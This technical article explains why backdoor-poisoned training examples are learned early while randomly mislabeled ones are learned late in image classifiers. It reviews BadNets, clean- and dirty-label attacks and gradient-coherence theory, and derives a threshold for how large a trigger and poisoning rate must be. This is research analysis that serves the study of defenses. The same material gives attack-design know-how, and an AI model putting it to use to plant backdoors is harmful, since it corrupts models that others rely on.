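# Why backdoor examples are learned first when other mislabeled examples are learned last

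## Two kinds of wrongly labeled example and when each is fitted

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their output through many simple arithmetic steps that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of example pictures, and some of those labels are usually wrong.

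Training examples can have wrong labels by accident or because an attacker planted them. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that teach the model to output a chosen class whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. A large enough network eventually fits both kinds of mislabeled example, meaning that it outputs the wrong labels they came with. Networks usually fit correctly labeled examples first and accidentally mislabeled ones late, but they often fit the attacker's examples before anything else.

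### One dog, two wrong labels

An annotator labeling CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, might click the wrong button and label a photograph of a dog "cat". The photograph is then a randomly mislabeled example. The picture itself is unchanged, and the error is unrelated to others in the set, such as a truck labeled "frog" or a ship labeled "deer". Researchers who study such errors mostly introduce them deliberately. For instance, in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023) gave each corrupted picture a label drawn at random from all the classes except the true one.

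Now suppose an attacker pastes a small checkered patch into one corner of the same photograph and labels the result "cat". The attacker does this to many other pictures too, of trucks, frogs and ships, always with the same patch and label. Each is a poisoned example. After training, the network handles ordinary pictures about as well as it would have without the poisoned examples, but it classifies a truck with the patch as a cat. The method goes back to BadNets, an attack that Tianyu Gu and colleagues published in 2017, and it needs few poisoned examples. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reproduced it on CIFAR-10 with about 75.

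The poisoning rate of such an attack is the share of the whole training set that is poisoned, here 75 out of 50,000 examples, or 0.15%. The attack success rate is the share of test pictures containing the trigger that the model assigns to the target class, not counting pictures that already belong to that class.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, distinguish dirty-label attacks, which add the trigger and change the label, from clean-label attacks, which alter only pictures that already belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct. A clean-label attacker would paste the patch onto real cats. Turner and colleagues found that this does little by itself, because a network can recognize the cat and relies little on the patch. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. Their own clean-label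 attack first distorts the cats slightly to make them hard to recognize. The puzzle of the reversed order concerns dirty-label attacks, since the early-fitted examples have wrong labels only in those attacks.

### Loss, epochs and gradients

The loss on an example measures how far the network's output is from the example's label. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the labeled class. With ten classes, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of about 2.3 on every example, and a network that is nearly certain of the label has a loss near zero. The loss is computed from the given label even when that label is wrong, so a low loss on the mislabeled dog means that the network now outputs "cat" for it.

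Training runs for tens or hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training set. Different groups of examples reach low loss at different times, and the order in which they do so is called the learning order.

Every example contributes to each adjustment of the parameters through its gradient. If $w_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $\ell_i$ for the loss on example $i$, $n$ for the number of examples and $\eta$ for the step size, gradient descent computes

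$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla \ell_i(w_t).$$

The term $\nabla \ell_i$ is the per-example gradient, and its negative is the direction in which example $i$ alone would move the parameters. Each training step follows the sum of these directions over the full set (in practice, over a small random batch), so contributions that point the same way add up and opposing ones cancel.

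Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures, then used it to compute the loss on a training set of 50,000 pictures, 100 of which were poisoned by the dirty-label recipe. The poisoned pictures tended to have high loss. About 20 of the 300 pictures with the highest loss were poisoned, while a random draw of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. A network that has never trained on the trigger therefore tends to give a poisoned picture high loss, much as it does any other mislabeled picture. Whatever makes poisoned pictures easy to fit must come from the rest of the training set.

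### Correct labels first, random errors late

The finding that networks usually learn mislabeled examples last goes back to Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST's handwritten digits, and tracked accuracy on the training set and on held-out pictures. Held-out accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then declined as the network fitted the rest of the training set. Random labels contain nothing that carries over to new pictures, so the early gains must have come from the correctly labeled examples and the later decline from the errors.

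Two further measurements by Arpit and colleagues fit this reading. They gauged the complexity of the learned function by the share of pictures so close to a class boundary that a tiny change to the input altered the network's output. This share rose steeply as the network moved on to the random labels. They also trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starting points. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time or wrongly nearly every time, while on random data the examples differed much less in how often it classified them correctly. Real data evidently contain some patterns that a network learns almost at once.

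The evidence about learning order is indirect here because it comes from held-out accuracy rather than separate curves for correctly and wrongly labeled examples. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, reported those curves for MNIST and found that the network learned the correctly labeled digits faster.

Much practical work depends on this order. Noise-robust training methods limit the harm done by wrong labels. One of the most common is small-loss selection, which treats the examples with the lowest current loss as correctly labeled and trains mainly on them. If poisoned examples have the lowest loss of all, small-loss selection would keep them.

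### Poisoned examples before clean ones

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured the opposite order directly. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set with each of nine attacks, trained a network on each poisoned set, and plotted the average loss on poisoned and on clean examples separately. In all nine runs the average poisoned loss fell faster than the clean loss over the first few epochs. In six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. (They later built a defense on these curves.)

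| Attack | Trigger | Kind of attack | Near-zero loss after two epochs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed grid patch | Dirty-label | Yes | 100% |
| Trojan | Fixed watermark | Dirty-label | Yes | 100% |
| Blend | Fixed overlay of random pixels | Dirty-label | Yes | 100% |
| Dynamic | Varies from picture to picture | Dirty-label | Yes | 100% |
| CL | Fixed grid plus a slight distortion | Clean-label | Yes | 99.83% |
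| DFST | Change of image style | Feature-space | Yes | 99.76% |
| SIG | Fixed wave pattern | Clean-label | No | 99.46% |
| LBA | Pattern found by optimization | Feature-space | No | 99.13% |
| FC | Pattern found by optimization | Feature-space | No | 88.52% |

Feature-space attacks target the network's internal representation of a picture more than its pixels. Li and colleagues class four of the attacks as dirty-label, and all four are among the six fast ones, so the finding is relevant to wrongly labeled examples. *DLP* (2024) reports the same order with a different measure, finding that early in training the network predicted the given label more often for poisoned examples than for clean ones.

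Li and colleagues also conclude that the stronger an attack is, the faster its loss falls. The table supports this only weakly, because all the success rates except FC's are within one percentage point of each other. Their comparison of poisoning rates is better evidence that the speed depends on something the attacker controls. When the BadNets poisoning rate rose from 1% to 5% and then to 10%, the poisoned loss fell faster each time.

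The curves are averages over groups. Li and colleagues warn that some poisoned examples can still have a high loss when the average is low, and that many clean examples also have a low loss after about 20 epochs. None of these experiments contained both kinds of error, since Arpit and colleagues used no triggers and Li and colleagues added no random label errors. The claim that the order reverses therefore relies on comparing each kind of error with clean examples, which are learned before the randomly mislabeled examples in one study and after the poisoned examples in the other.

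The list of attacks is also somewhat selective. Li and colleagues point out that a hard-to-learn trigger would fail or need a much higher poisoning rate, and that few people would publish it. This makes it less surprising that the pattern held for all nine attacks.

The reversal is common but not universal. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, found it in most runs, but in some runs with BadNets the poisoned loss fell more slowly than the clean loss. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) proposed small-loss selection as a remedy for backdoors too, which makes sense only if the network fits clean examples before poisoned ones. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) assumes that a network memorizes the trigger late when only 100 training examples carry it.

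### Three candidate explanations

Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns first, by "taking advantage of patterns shared by multiple training examples". In their data, only the correctly labeled pictures had such patterns. In a poisoned training set, the trigger is also such a pattern, and their conclusion doesn't require the labels to be correct. Learning backdoor examples first therefore contradicts the shorthand that networks learn correct labels first, but it is consistent with the original conclusion. It is still unclear which part of that conclusion explains the learning order, and there are three candidates.

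One possible cause is that the poisoned pictures share a trigger. A single association, from patch to "cat", fits all of them at once, while the network must fit the mislabeled dog separately. If sharing is the cause, the network should learn the poisoned pictures last when each has a different patch, and earlier when more of them have the same patch. The BadNets runs at three poisoning rates support the second prediction. There is also evidence that networks fit poisoned pictures through the trigger rather than one by one. In the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, the loss on poisoned pictures was low with the trigger but stayed high throughout training when they removed it. The Dynamic attack is harder to explain, because its trigger varies from picture to picture, yet its loss was almost zero after two epochs. However, a single generator network produces all of its triggers,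 so they may have more in common than their appearance suggests.

Chatterjee explains why ordinary label errors are learned late in terms of gradient coherence, the degree to which the gradients of a group of examples point the same way. A hundred gradients of equal length add up to a vector a hundred times as long as each if they all point the same way, but only ten times as long if they are mutually perpendicular. Groups with coherent gradients therefore dominate the update, and their loss falls first. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reports higher coherence for correctly labeled than for wrongly labeled examples, as this explanation requires. Applied to backdoors, the explanation predicts that poisoned examples have even more coherent gradients than clean ones early in training, and that poisoned examples with less coherent gradients will not be learned before clean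 examples, whether or not every picture carries the same patch.

Papers on backdoors most often attribute this early learning to the trigger's simplicity. A small patch in a fixed place is easier to detect than a cat, which appears in many poses, colors and settings. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) cites simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, and *DLP* adds that attackers choose easily learned triggers on purpose. If simplicity is the cause, a more complicated trigger on the same number of pictures should make the network learn the poisoned examples later, perhaps after the clean ones.

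These may be steps in one causal chain. The poisoned pictures share a patch. If the patch is simple enough for a barely trained network to respond to it, it produces a common component in their gradients. These components add up, and the loss falls. On this view, sharing and simplicity make the gradients coherent, and that coherence lowers the loss.

Ordinary backdoor attacks cannot show whether a trigger must be simple as well as shared to be learned early, because their triggers tend to be both. Simplicity is even hard to define without sharing, since a mark that appears on one picture predicts only that picture's label. Testing the two conditions separately requires artificial cases, such as a complicated pattern on thousands of pictures with the same label. The network should fit those pictures early if sharing is enough, and late if the pattern must also be simple.

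## Theory: why isolated wrong labels are fitted late

Most theory on this question concerns random label errors, not backdoors. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin offer the most direct explanation of late fitting. A randomly mislabeled dog image still looks like the other dog images in the training set, most of which are labeled correctly. Early in training, the gradients from the correctly labeled images cancel those from the mislabeled ones, so the network learns almost as if the errors were absent.

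### How a wrong label reverses a gradient

Take a network that only has to tell dogs from cats. For a picture $x$ it computes a raw score $h(w;x)$, then converts the score into a number $f(w;x)$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the picture shows a cat. The label $y$ is 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". With cross-entropy loss, the per-example gradient is

$$\nabla \ell_i(w) = \big(f(w;x_i) - y_i\big)\,\nabla h(w;x_i).$$

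The derivative $\nabla h$ is the direction of parameter change that raises this picture's score fastest. It depends on the picture but not on the label, which affects the loss gradient only through the prediction error $f - y$. An untrained network outputs about 0.5 for every picture, so the prediction error is about $+0.5$ for a dog labeled "dog" and about $-0.5$ for the same dog labeled "cat". Flipping the label therefore reverses the loss gradient's direction and keeps its length roughly the same.

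For the gradients of different dogs to cancel, their derivatives must also point in similar directions. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin prove a result about this for infinitely wide two-layer networks with random starting parameters. If the network is linear, the angle between two derivatives equals the angle between the two inputs. If it uses the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, the angle $\theta_h$ between the derivatives follows from the angle $\theta_d$ between the inputs:

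$$\cos\theta_h = \Big(1-\frac{\theta_d}{\pi}\Big)\cos\theta_d + \frac{\sin\theta_d}{2\pi}.$$

Inputs 30° apart have derivatives about 37° apart, and inputs at right angles have derivatives about 81° apart. More similar inputs have more similar derivatives throughout this range. The researchers computed the angles for networks with two, three and five layers of 512 units and found the same or a similar relation.

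The theorem is about raw inputs, but the argument also needs images of the same class to be more alike than images of different classes. Two photographs of dogs can differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of a dog and a cat on the same sofa. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin presume that images of the same class tend to be more alike, and they checked the consequence on two MNIST digits with 30% of the labels flipped. The gradients of correctly labeled images of a digit lay at fairly small angles to their average. The gradients of mislabeled images lay at large angles to that average, and their sum pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction. Photographs would be a harder test, because MNIST digits are centered and look much alike within a class.

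### How the cancellation begins and ends

Suppose the training set has 100 dogs, 30 of them labeled "cat", and for simplicity that all 100 derivatives are identical. The 70 clean gradients add up to $70 \times 0.5 = 35$ units in one direction, and the 30 mislabeled ones add up to 15 units in the opposite direction, which leaves 20 units in the clean direction. If all 100 dogs were labeled correctly, the total would be 50 units, so the wrong labels shorten the step to 40% of its length without changing its direction.

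If a share $\delta$ of the labels is wrong, the clean gradients of a class start out $(1-\delta)/\delta$ times as large as the mislabeled ones, so they are larger whenever $\delta$ is below half. Each step then lowers the cat score of every dog, including the 30 labeled "cat", so the loss on those 30 rises. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin observed this in a network trained to tell sevens from nines with 40% of the labels wrong. Its error rate on the mislabeled digits, measured against the given labels, started near 50% and climbed toward 100% because the network was learning to classify the digits correctly. The loss on mislabeled examples also rose at first on all ten MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10.

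Clean examples have a larger advantage when there are more classes. An untrained ten-class network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so the prediction error on the "dog" output is 0.9 for a clean dog and 0.1 for a mislabeled one. With $C$ classes, the starting ratio becomes about $(C-1)(1-\delta)/\delta$, or 13.5 for CIFAR-10 with 40% noise. By this formula, clean examples would stay ahead even with 80% of the labels wrong, although the paper assumes throughout that less than half are wrong. This fits the runs of Arpit and colleagues, in which held-out accuracy peaked early even with most labels randomized.

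The clean examples' advantage shrinks as the network learns. Once it outputs 0.3 on average for the 100 dogs, the 70 clean gradients add up to $70 \times 0.3 = 21$ units and the 30 mislabeled ones to $30 \times 0.7 = 21$, so they cancel. The network can then no longer lower the loss using features that all the dogs share. It can only use differences between individual pictures, and it uses these to fit the wrong labels one by one. In the experiment with sevens and nines, the ratio of clean to mislabeled gradients fell from 1.5 to about 1 by the time test error was lowest. After that, the network fitted both groups until it made no training errors.

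The proofs cover only the early part of this process. They assume an infinitely wide network, whose derivatives stay fixed during training, and random errors in fewer than half of the labels. They also assume that, for part of training, the summed gradient of the mislabeled examples in each class points exactly opposite to that of the clean examples. If this were always true, training would stop once the two sums cancelled, and the network would never fit the wrong labels. The explanation of late memorization therefore relies on the experiments.

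### Proofs for simpler data

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves both halves for a much simpler case. The data form two clouds of points, centered at $+\mathbf{v}$ and $-\mathbf{v}$, in a space with almost as many dimensions as there are examples. Each point is its cloud's center plus its own random noise. The classifier is linear, with no hidden layers.

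At first the prediction errors all have about the same size, so the gradient is roughly an average over the examples. The noise in individual examples mostly averages out and most labels are correct, so the classifier moves toward $\mathbf{v}$. During this phase the share of mislabeled points that it assigns to their true cloud rises from about half to more than 99.99%. Meanwhile the gradients of clean points shrink and those of mislabeled points grow. The overall gradient then turns toward directions perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, and a high-dimensional space has enough of them for the classifier to fit every wrong label eventually. Wrong labels can therefore be fitted late even without a neural network.

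*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) gives an earlier proof for a network with one hidden layer. The proof assumes that the inputs form tight clusters and that each cluster has a single true label. After a number of steps at most proportional to the number of clusters, the network predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabeled ones.

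The proof uses the Jacobian, a matrix in which each row is the derivative of the network's output on one training example with respect to the parameters. Examples in the same cluster have nearly identical rows, so the matrix has a few large singular values and many small ones. Each singular value measures how strongly parameter changes affect the outputs along one direction. The error from not yet having fitted the true labels lies along directions with large singular values, while the error from wrong labels lies along directions with small ones, because fitting wrong labels requires different outputs for nearly identical inputs. With squared loss, which the proof uses, the error along a direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of its singular value, so a direction with a singular value one tenth as large takes about a hundred times as long to fit. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak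 computed the singular values for 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes and automobiles and found that only 10 to 20 were larger than a tenth of the largest.

The assumptions are restrictive. Class labels are numbers between $-1$ and $1$, and the share of wrong labels in each cluster must be less than one eighth of the gap between neighboring class labels. This allows at most 25% wrong labels with two classes and under 3% with ten. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin object more to the clusters themselves, because the proof in effect assumes that every mislabeled example has several clean ones at the same location, which is often untrue of real datasets. Their own argument assumes only that examples in the same class generally resemble each other.

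All of these proofs apply to linear models or to networks whose derivatives barely change during training, and practical networks often don't behave that way. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) drops this restriction for a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters to each part of an input. Each input consists of a signal $\pm\mu$ shared by its whole class and a patch of random noise unique to that input. The paper proves that the network first assigns every example to its true class, and later fits a substantial share of the wrong labels through the noise patches. In an experiment on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy on the flipped labels first fell and then rose to 100%.

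This model also shows how sharing trades off against strength. All $n$ examples contribute to learning the signal (the mislabeled ones negatively), while each noise patch appears in one example only. If the noise has $d$ components of variance $\sigma^2$, the signal's early growth relative to that of a single noise patch is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{n\,\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2 d}.$$

A weak feature shared by enough examples can therefore grow faster than a strong one. The proof covers only random errors, and the paper leaves "structured or adversarial noise" to future research.

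### The coherent-gradients hypothesis

Chatterjee's explanation, gradient coherence, is more general because it doesn't depend on a particular kind of data or network. He hypothesizes that similar examples have similar gradients, so training favors changes that help many examples at once.

His illustration has two examples, $a$ and $b$. The network can fit each of them in two equally good ways, one that works only for that example and one that works for both. If $g_{ab}$ is the gradient component they share, and $g_{a_1}$ and $g_{b_1}$ are their individual components, the total is

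$$g = g_{a_1} + 2\,g_{ab} + g_{b_1}.$$

The shared component counts twice. With a thousand such examples it would count a thousand times, and each individual component still only once.

The hypothesis is compatible with the cancellation argument, but they make different predictions about the early loss on mislabeled examples. An example that merely has little in common with the others should be slow to fit. Its loss should rise only if similar examples have a different label. Mislabeled pictures usually meet both conditions. Coherence alone would produce the results in *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation* (2021), which found that networks learn easy and difficult examples at the same time but at different speeds, and that easy examples have much more similar gradients.

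Chatterjee tested the hypothesis by changing gradient descent. For every parameter, he clipped the most extreme per-example gradients in each batch of 100 MNIST digits, which weakens directions that only a few examples support. When he clipped at least two values at each end, training accuracy never exceeded the share of labels that were correct, so the network had largely stopped fitting the errors. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between coherence and speed, because it shows that memorization depends on those isolated gradients. With heavy clipping, however, accuracy peaked and then fell, partly because the clipped steps no longer reliably reduced the loss.

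Later work mostly supports the idea. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) credits the first large-scale confirmation to Zielinski and colleagues (2020), who suppressed weakly supported directions with methods that needed less computation. This greatly narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, even with heavy label noise. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) studies training with steps almost too large to be stable, which affects some groups of examples more than others. The effect disappeared when the researchers displaced a group's examples the same distance in random directions instead of a common one, a result that gradient size alone could not explain.

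Coherence also changes during training. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes Chatterjee and Zielinski's conclusion that the link between aligned gradients and generalization "is complicated". It also notes that a few difficult examples strongly influence the total gradient once the network classifies the ordinary ones correctly. The hypothesis is therefore most useful for the first epochs, which is also when the order in which the network learns clean and poisoned examples is decided.

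### A case where wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report the opposite order without any backdoor. They trained two-layer networks to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113), using the entire training set at each step, and replaced a share of the answers with random ones. Early in training, accuracy on the wrong answers rose sooner than accuracy on the correct ones with several optimizers.

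They explain this by a larger push per example for the smaller, mislabeled group. The explanation is incomplete, because the clean and mislabeled gradients partly oppose each other in their experiments, and this opposition reduces the push per example more for the smaller group. Another possible reason is that similar inputs in this task have conflicting correct labels, since two sums that share one number, such as 5 + 8 and 5 + 9, never have the same answer. Clean examples then lack the coherent gradients they have in picture data, at least until the network learns the arithmetic rule. If this is right, the result is an exception to "clean first" but is still consistent with the coherent-gradients hypothesis.

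Liu and Lu also report the effect on MNIST, but the evidence there is weak. With 5% of the labels wrong, accuracy after one epoch was 10.87% on mislabeled digits and 2.86% on clean ones. Each step used all the data, so one epoch was a single step. A network that classifies only 2.86% of digits correctly gets the other 97.14% wrong. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other digits, it will match about 10.8% of them by chance. The figures therefore don't show that the network had fitted any wrong labels. One step later, accuracy was 46.29% on clean digits and 6.47% on mislabeled ones. Liu and Lu expect the early lead of wrong labels to weaken or vanish with the small batches that most training uses.

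### What a mislabeled picture lacks

A wrong label alone does not delay fitting. *Late Stopping* (2023), a method that discards the examples a network learns last, failed to remove some mislabeled pictures because they resembled common kinds of picture in the wrong class. If a dog labeled "cat" looks like a typical cat, its features predict that label, so training on correctly labeled cats helps the network fit the dog too.

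The theories of late fitting assume that a mislabeled input contains nothing that predicts its wrong label, apart from details unique to that input. Its other features also appear in many correctly labeled examples, whose gradients push the model away from the wrong label. This assumption fails for backdoors, because every poisoned picture contains a trigger that predicts the wrong label and does not appear in clean pictures.

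## Theory: what a shared trigger adds

A trigger gives the gradients of the poisoned examples a common component that no clean example opposes. A model small enough to solve by hand shows how large this component must be for the poisoned examples to be learned before the clean ones. Published theory only partly covers the question. Some theorems describe the order in which a network learns shared features, but they assume correct labels. Theories of backdoors mostly describe the model after training.

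### An illustration with a linear classifier

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. The classifier has one weight vector $w_k$ for each of $K$ classes. For an input $x$ it computes a score $z_k = w_k \cdot x$ for every class, called the logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$f_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The $K$ classes are equally large. Every clean example of class $c$ is the same vector $u_c$, with squared length $a$, and the class vectors are mutually perpendicular. The attacker picks a share $p$ of the examples in every class, adds a trigger vector $t$ to them and labels them with the target class $T$. The trigger has squared length $b$ and is perpendicular to all the class vectors. All weights start at zero, so the classifier initially gives every class probability $1/K$.

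With cross-entropy loss, each example pulls the weights of its labeled class toward its own input and pushes the weights of every other class away from it. With $K$ classes and all weights at zero, the pull has strength $1-1/K$ and each push has strength $1/K$, which is 0.9 and 0.1 for ten classes.

Consider a clean dog, where "dog" is not the target class. Only inputs that contain the dog vector can change its logits, and they make up $1/K$ of the training set. A share $1-p$ of them have the label "dog" and raise the dog logit. The other $p$ have the target label and lower it. The logit of the correct label therefore first grows at the speed

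$$\frac{a}{K}\Big[(1-p)\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big) - \frac{p}{K}\Big] = \frac{a}{K}\Big(1-p-\frac{1}{K}\Big).$$

For a poisoned dog, the relevant logit is that of the target class, "cat". The dog vector contributes to it in the same way, but with the roles of the two labels exchanged. The trigger adds a second term, because every poisoned example in the training set contains it and has the label "cat":

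$$\frac{a}{K}\Big(p-\frac{1}{K}\Big) + p\,b\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big).$$

In this model, the changes in an input's $K$ logits always sum to zero, so at the start the loss on an example falls exactly as fast as its label's logit grows. A negative speed means the loss rises.

Without the trigger term, the poisoned dog would be an ordinary mislabeled dog. Its speed would be negative whenever $p$ is below $1/K$, because the clean dogs outvote it. The trigger term has no such opposition. Poisoned examples lead when it is large enough to make up the difference, which happens when

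$$\frac{b}{a} > \frac{1-2p}{p\,(K-1)}.$$

With ten classes, the trigger's squared length must exceed 0.89 times that of a class vector at a poisoning rate of 10%, 2 times at 5%, 10.9 times at 1% and 22 times at 0.5%. The table gives the starting speeds for $K=10$, $a=1$ and $b=4$, and includes some training sets that have no shared trigger.

| Training set | Clean example | Wrongly labeled example |
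|---|---|---|
| 5% poisoned, one trigger | 0.085 | 0.175 |
| 0.5% poisoned, one trigger | 0.0895 | 0.0085 |
| 5% poisoned, a different trigger on each example | 0.085 | −0.0049 |
| 40% of labels flipped at random | 0.05 | −0.0056 |
| 40% of labels flipped, always to the same wrong class for each true class | 0.05 | 0.03 |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the model initially learns the poisoned examples about twice as fast as the clean ones. At 0.5%, with the same trigger, it learns them about a tenth as fast as the clean ones, so the clean examples are learned first, as usual. For this trigger, the two speeds are equal at a poisoning rate of about 2.6%.

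The two rows with flipped labels show the effect of consistent errors without a trigger. When the wrong labels are random, a mislabeled dog gets support from only the few other dogs with the same wrong label, and its loss rises at first. If every mislabeled dog has the label "cat", the loss on these dogs falls from the start, but more slowly than the loss on clean dogs, because both groups have the same features and the clean group is larger. In this model, mislabeled examples are therefore learned first only if they share both a wrong label and a feature that the clean inputs lack.

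Real examples also have private features, which are details that no other example contains. A private feature of squared length $s$ adds only $(s/n)(1-1/K)$ to the speed, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples and $s=1$, this is 0.000018. The same formula with $s=4$ gives the row with a different trigger on each example, because a pattern that appears only once is a private feature, even if it is conspicuous.

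If the attacker divides the 5% equally between two perpendicular triggers, the trigger term halves and the poisoned examples start exactly as fast as the clean ones. With three such triggers, they start slower. If the triggers differ but overlap, the average inner product between them replaces $b$. The poisoned examples can therefore still start faster than the clean ones if the triggers vary from picture to picture, as in the Dynamic attack, but overlap enough.

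### What the starting speeds leave out

The formula for poisoned examples contains the product $pb$, which combines two of the candidate explanations. Here $p$ is the share of examples that have the trigger, and $b$ measures how strongly the classifier responds to it. The gradients from these examples add up because they point the same way along $t$. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* describes the same accumulation across a training batch.

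The illustration mostly leaves out the trigger's simplicity. For a linear classifier, every trigger is a direction in the input, and the classifier can respond to all directions from the first step. Some patterns are not directions, such as a pair of marks that predicts the label only when both or neither are present. A network would first have to build a feature that detects the combination, and until then $b$ would be close to zero however many pictures contained the marks. The calculation shows that a shared trigger can be enough to reverse the learning order if the model can already detect it.

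In a real network, $a$ and $b$ correspond to how similar the derivatives of the network's output are for two pictures that share a class ($a$) or a trigger ($b$), not to lengths in pixels. A small patch can matter as much as a large animal because the pasted patch is identical every time, whereas two photographs of dogs may have little in common. The illustration does not show how large $b/a$ is for a given attack.

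Two of its predictions agree with experiments. In an earlier version of their benchmark, Wu and colleagues report that the loss on poisoned examples falls faster when the attacker poisons more examples or makes the trigger stronger. Li and colleagues also found the effect of poisoning more examples. Neither result tests the threshold precisely, because nobody measured $a$ and $b$.

These speeds also apply only at the start of training, because each example's influence depends on its current prediction error, which changes as the classifier learns. With 0.5% poisoning, the clean examples lead at first. Once the classifier recognizes the ten classes, the clean examples have small errors and contribute little to the gradient. A poisoned dog still looks mostly like a dog, so its error on the "cat" output is now close to 1. The poisoned examples then raise the trigger's contribution to the "cat"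 logit at a speed of about $pb = 0.02$, slightly faster than at the start. The clean examples cannot reverse this because they do not contain the trigger.

In a training set of 50,000, that poisoning rate amounts to 250 examples, so the trigger's contribution grows 250 times as fast as that of an equally long private feature. Even after a slow start, the classifier can therefore learn the backdoor long before it memorizes isolated errors. This fits the exceptional BadNets runs of Wu and colleagues, which started slowly but had a high attack success rate by the end.

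The trigger also changes how well the classifier can eventually fit the wrong labels. Using only the class vectors, the classifier cannot tell a clean dog from a mislabeled one. With 40% random flips, it does best by giving each true class a probability of 0.6 and each wrong class about 0.044. The loss on the mislabeled examples then rises from 2.30 to about 3.11, and only private features can bring it back down. If all the wrong labels of a class agree, the loss on them can fall only to about 0.92. With a trigger, the classifier can bring the loss on both clean and poisoned examples arbitrarily close to zero without memorizing any of them.

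### Theorems about learning order

The closest published results concern spurious correlations. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but doesn't help define the class. For example, if most waterbirds in a set of photographs appear in front of water, a network can learn to identify them by the background. Features that define the class are called core features.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, prove how fast a two-layer network picks up such a feature. The proof uses an earlier result that these networks behave almost like linear models at the start of training. For two classes, the spurious feature $v_s$ contributes to the output after $t$ steps in proportion to

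$$t\,\lVert v_s\rVert^2\;\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n},$$

where $n_{c,s}$ is the number of examples of class $c$ that have the feature and $n_{c',s}$ is the number in the other class. A trigger that appears only with the target label has $n_{c',s}=0$. The expression is then proportional to the poisoning rate times the trigger's squared length, the same product $pb$ as in the illustration.

The theorem does not directly cover backdoor attacks because it assumes that every example has the core feature of its labeled class, and a poisoned dog image labeled "cat" lacks the core feature of cats. It therefore supports the trigger term but leaves out the opposing effect of clean dog images.

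Early in training, a network can rely almost entirely on a shared feature. Yang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, with most examples of each digit in one color. Until the second epoch, the network's output depended almost entirely on color.

They also define simplicity by a feature's noise-to-signal ratio, which is the size of its random variation divided by its length. Features with a lower ratio are simpler to learn. Later in the early phase, if the spurious feature has a much lower ratio than the core feature, the network's output on most examples depends almost only on the spurious feature. A patch that is identical in every poisoned example has almost no variation, so it is very simple. A weak trigger whose effect varies between pictures is less simple, even if all poisoned examples have it.

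Linear behavior at the start is an approximation, and nonlinear networks can magnify small differences in speed. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, study a two-layer convolutional network that cubes the response of each filter. Let $x_\tau$ measure how well a filter matches a feature at step $\tau$. They show that it grows roughly as

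$$x_{\tau+1} = x_\tau + \eta A\,x_\tau^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ depends on the feature's strength and on how consistently it predicts the label. A filter that already matches a feature well improves faster, so a small lead compounds. If two features start from the same match and one has twice the value of $A$, the weaker one has only doubled its small initial match by the time the stronger one takes off.

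For a core feature of strength $\beta_c$ and a spurious feature of strength $\beta_s$ that agrees with the label in a share $\hat\alpha$ of the examples, the network learns the spurious feature first if

$$\beta_c^3 < \beta_s^3\,(2\hat\alpha-1).$$

Deng and colleagues prove that if a spurious feature is strong enough, the network has barely learned the core feature by the time it has learned the spurious one. If the spurious feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, it needs to be only about 4% stronger than the core feature for this to happen.

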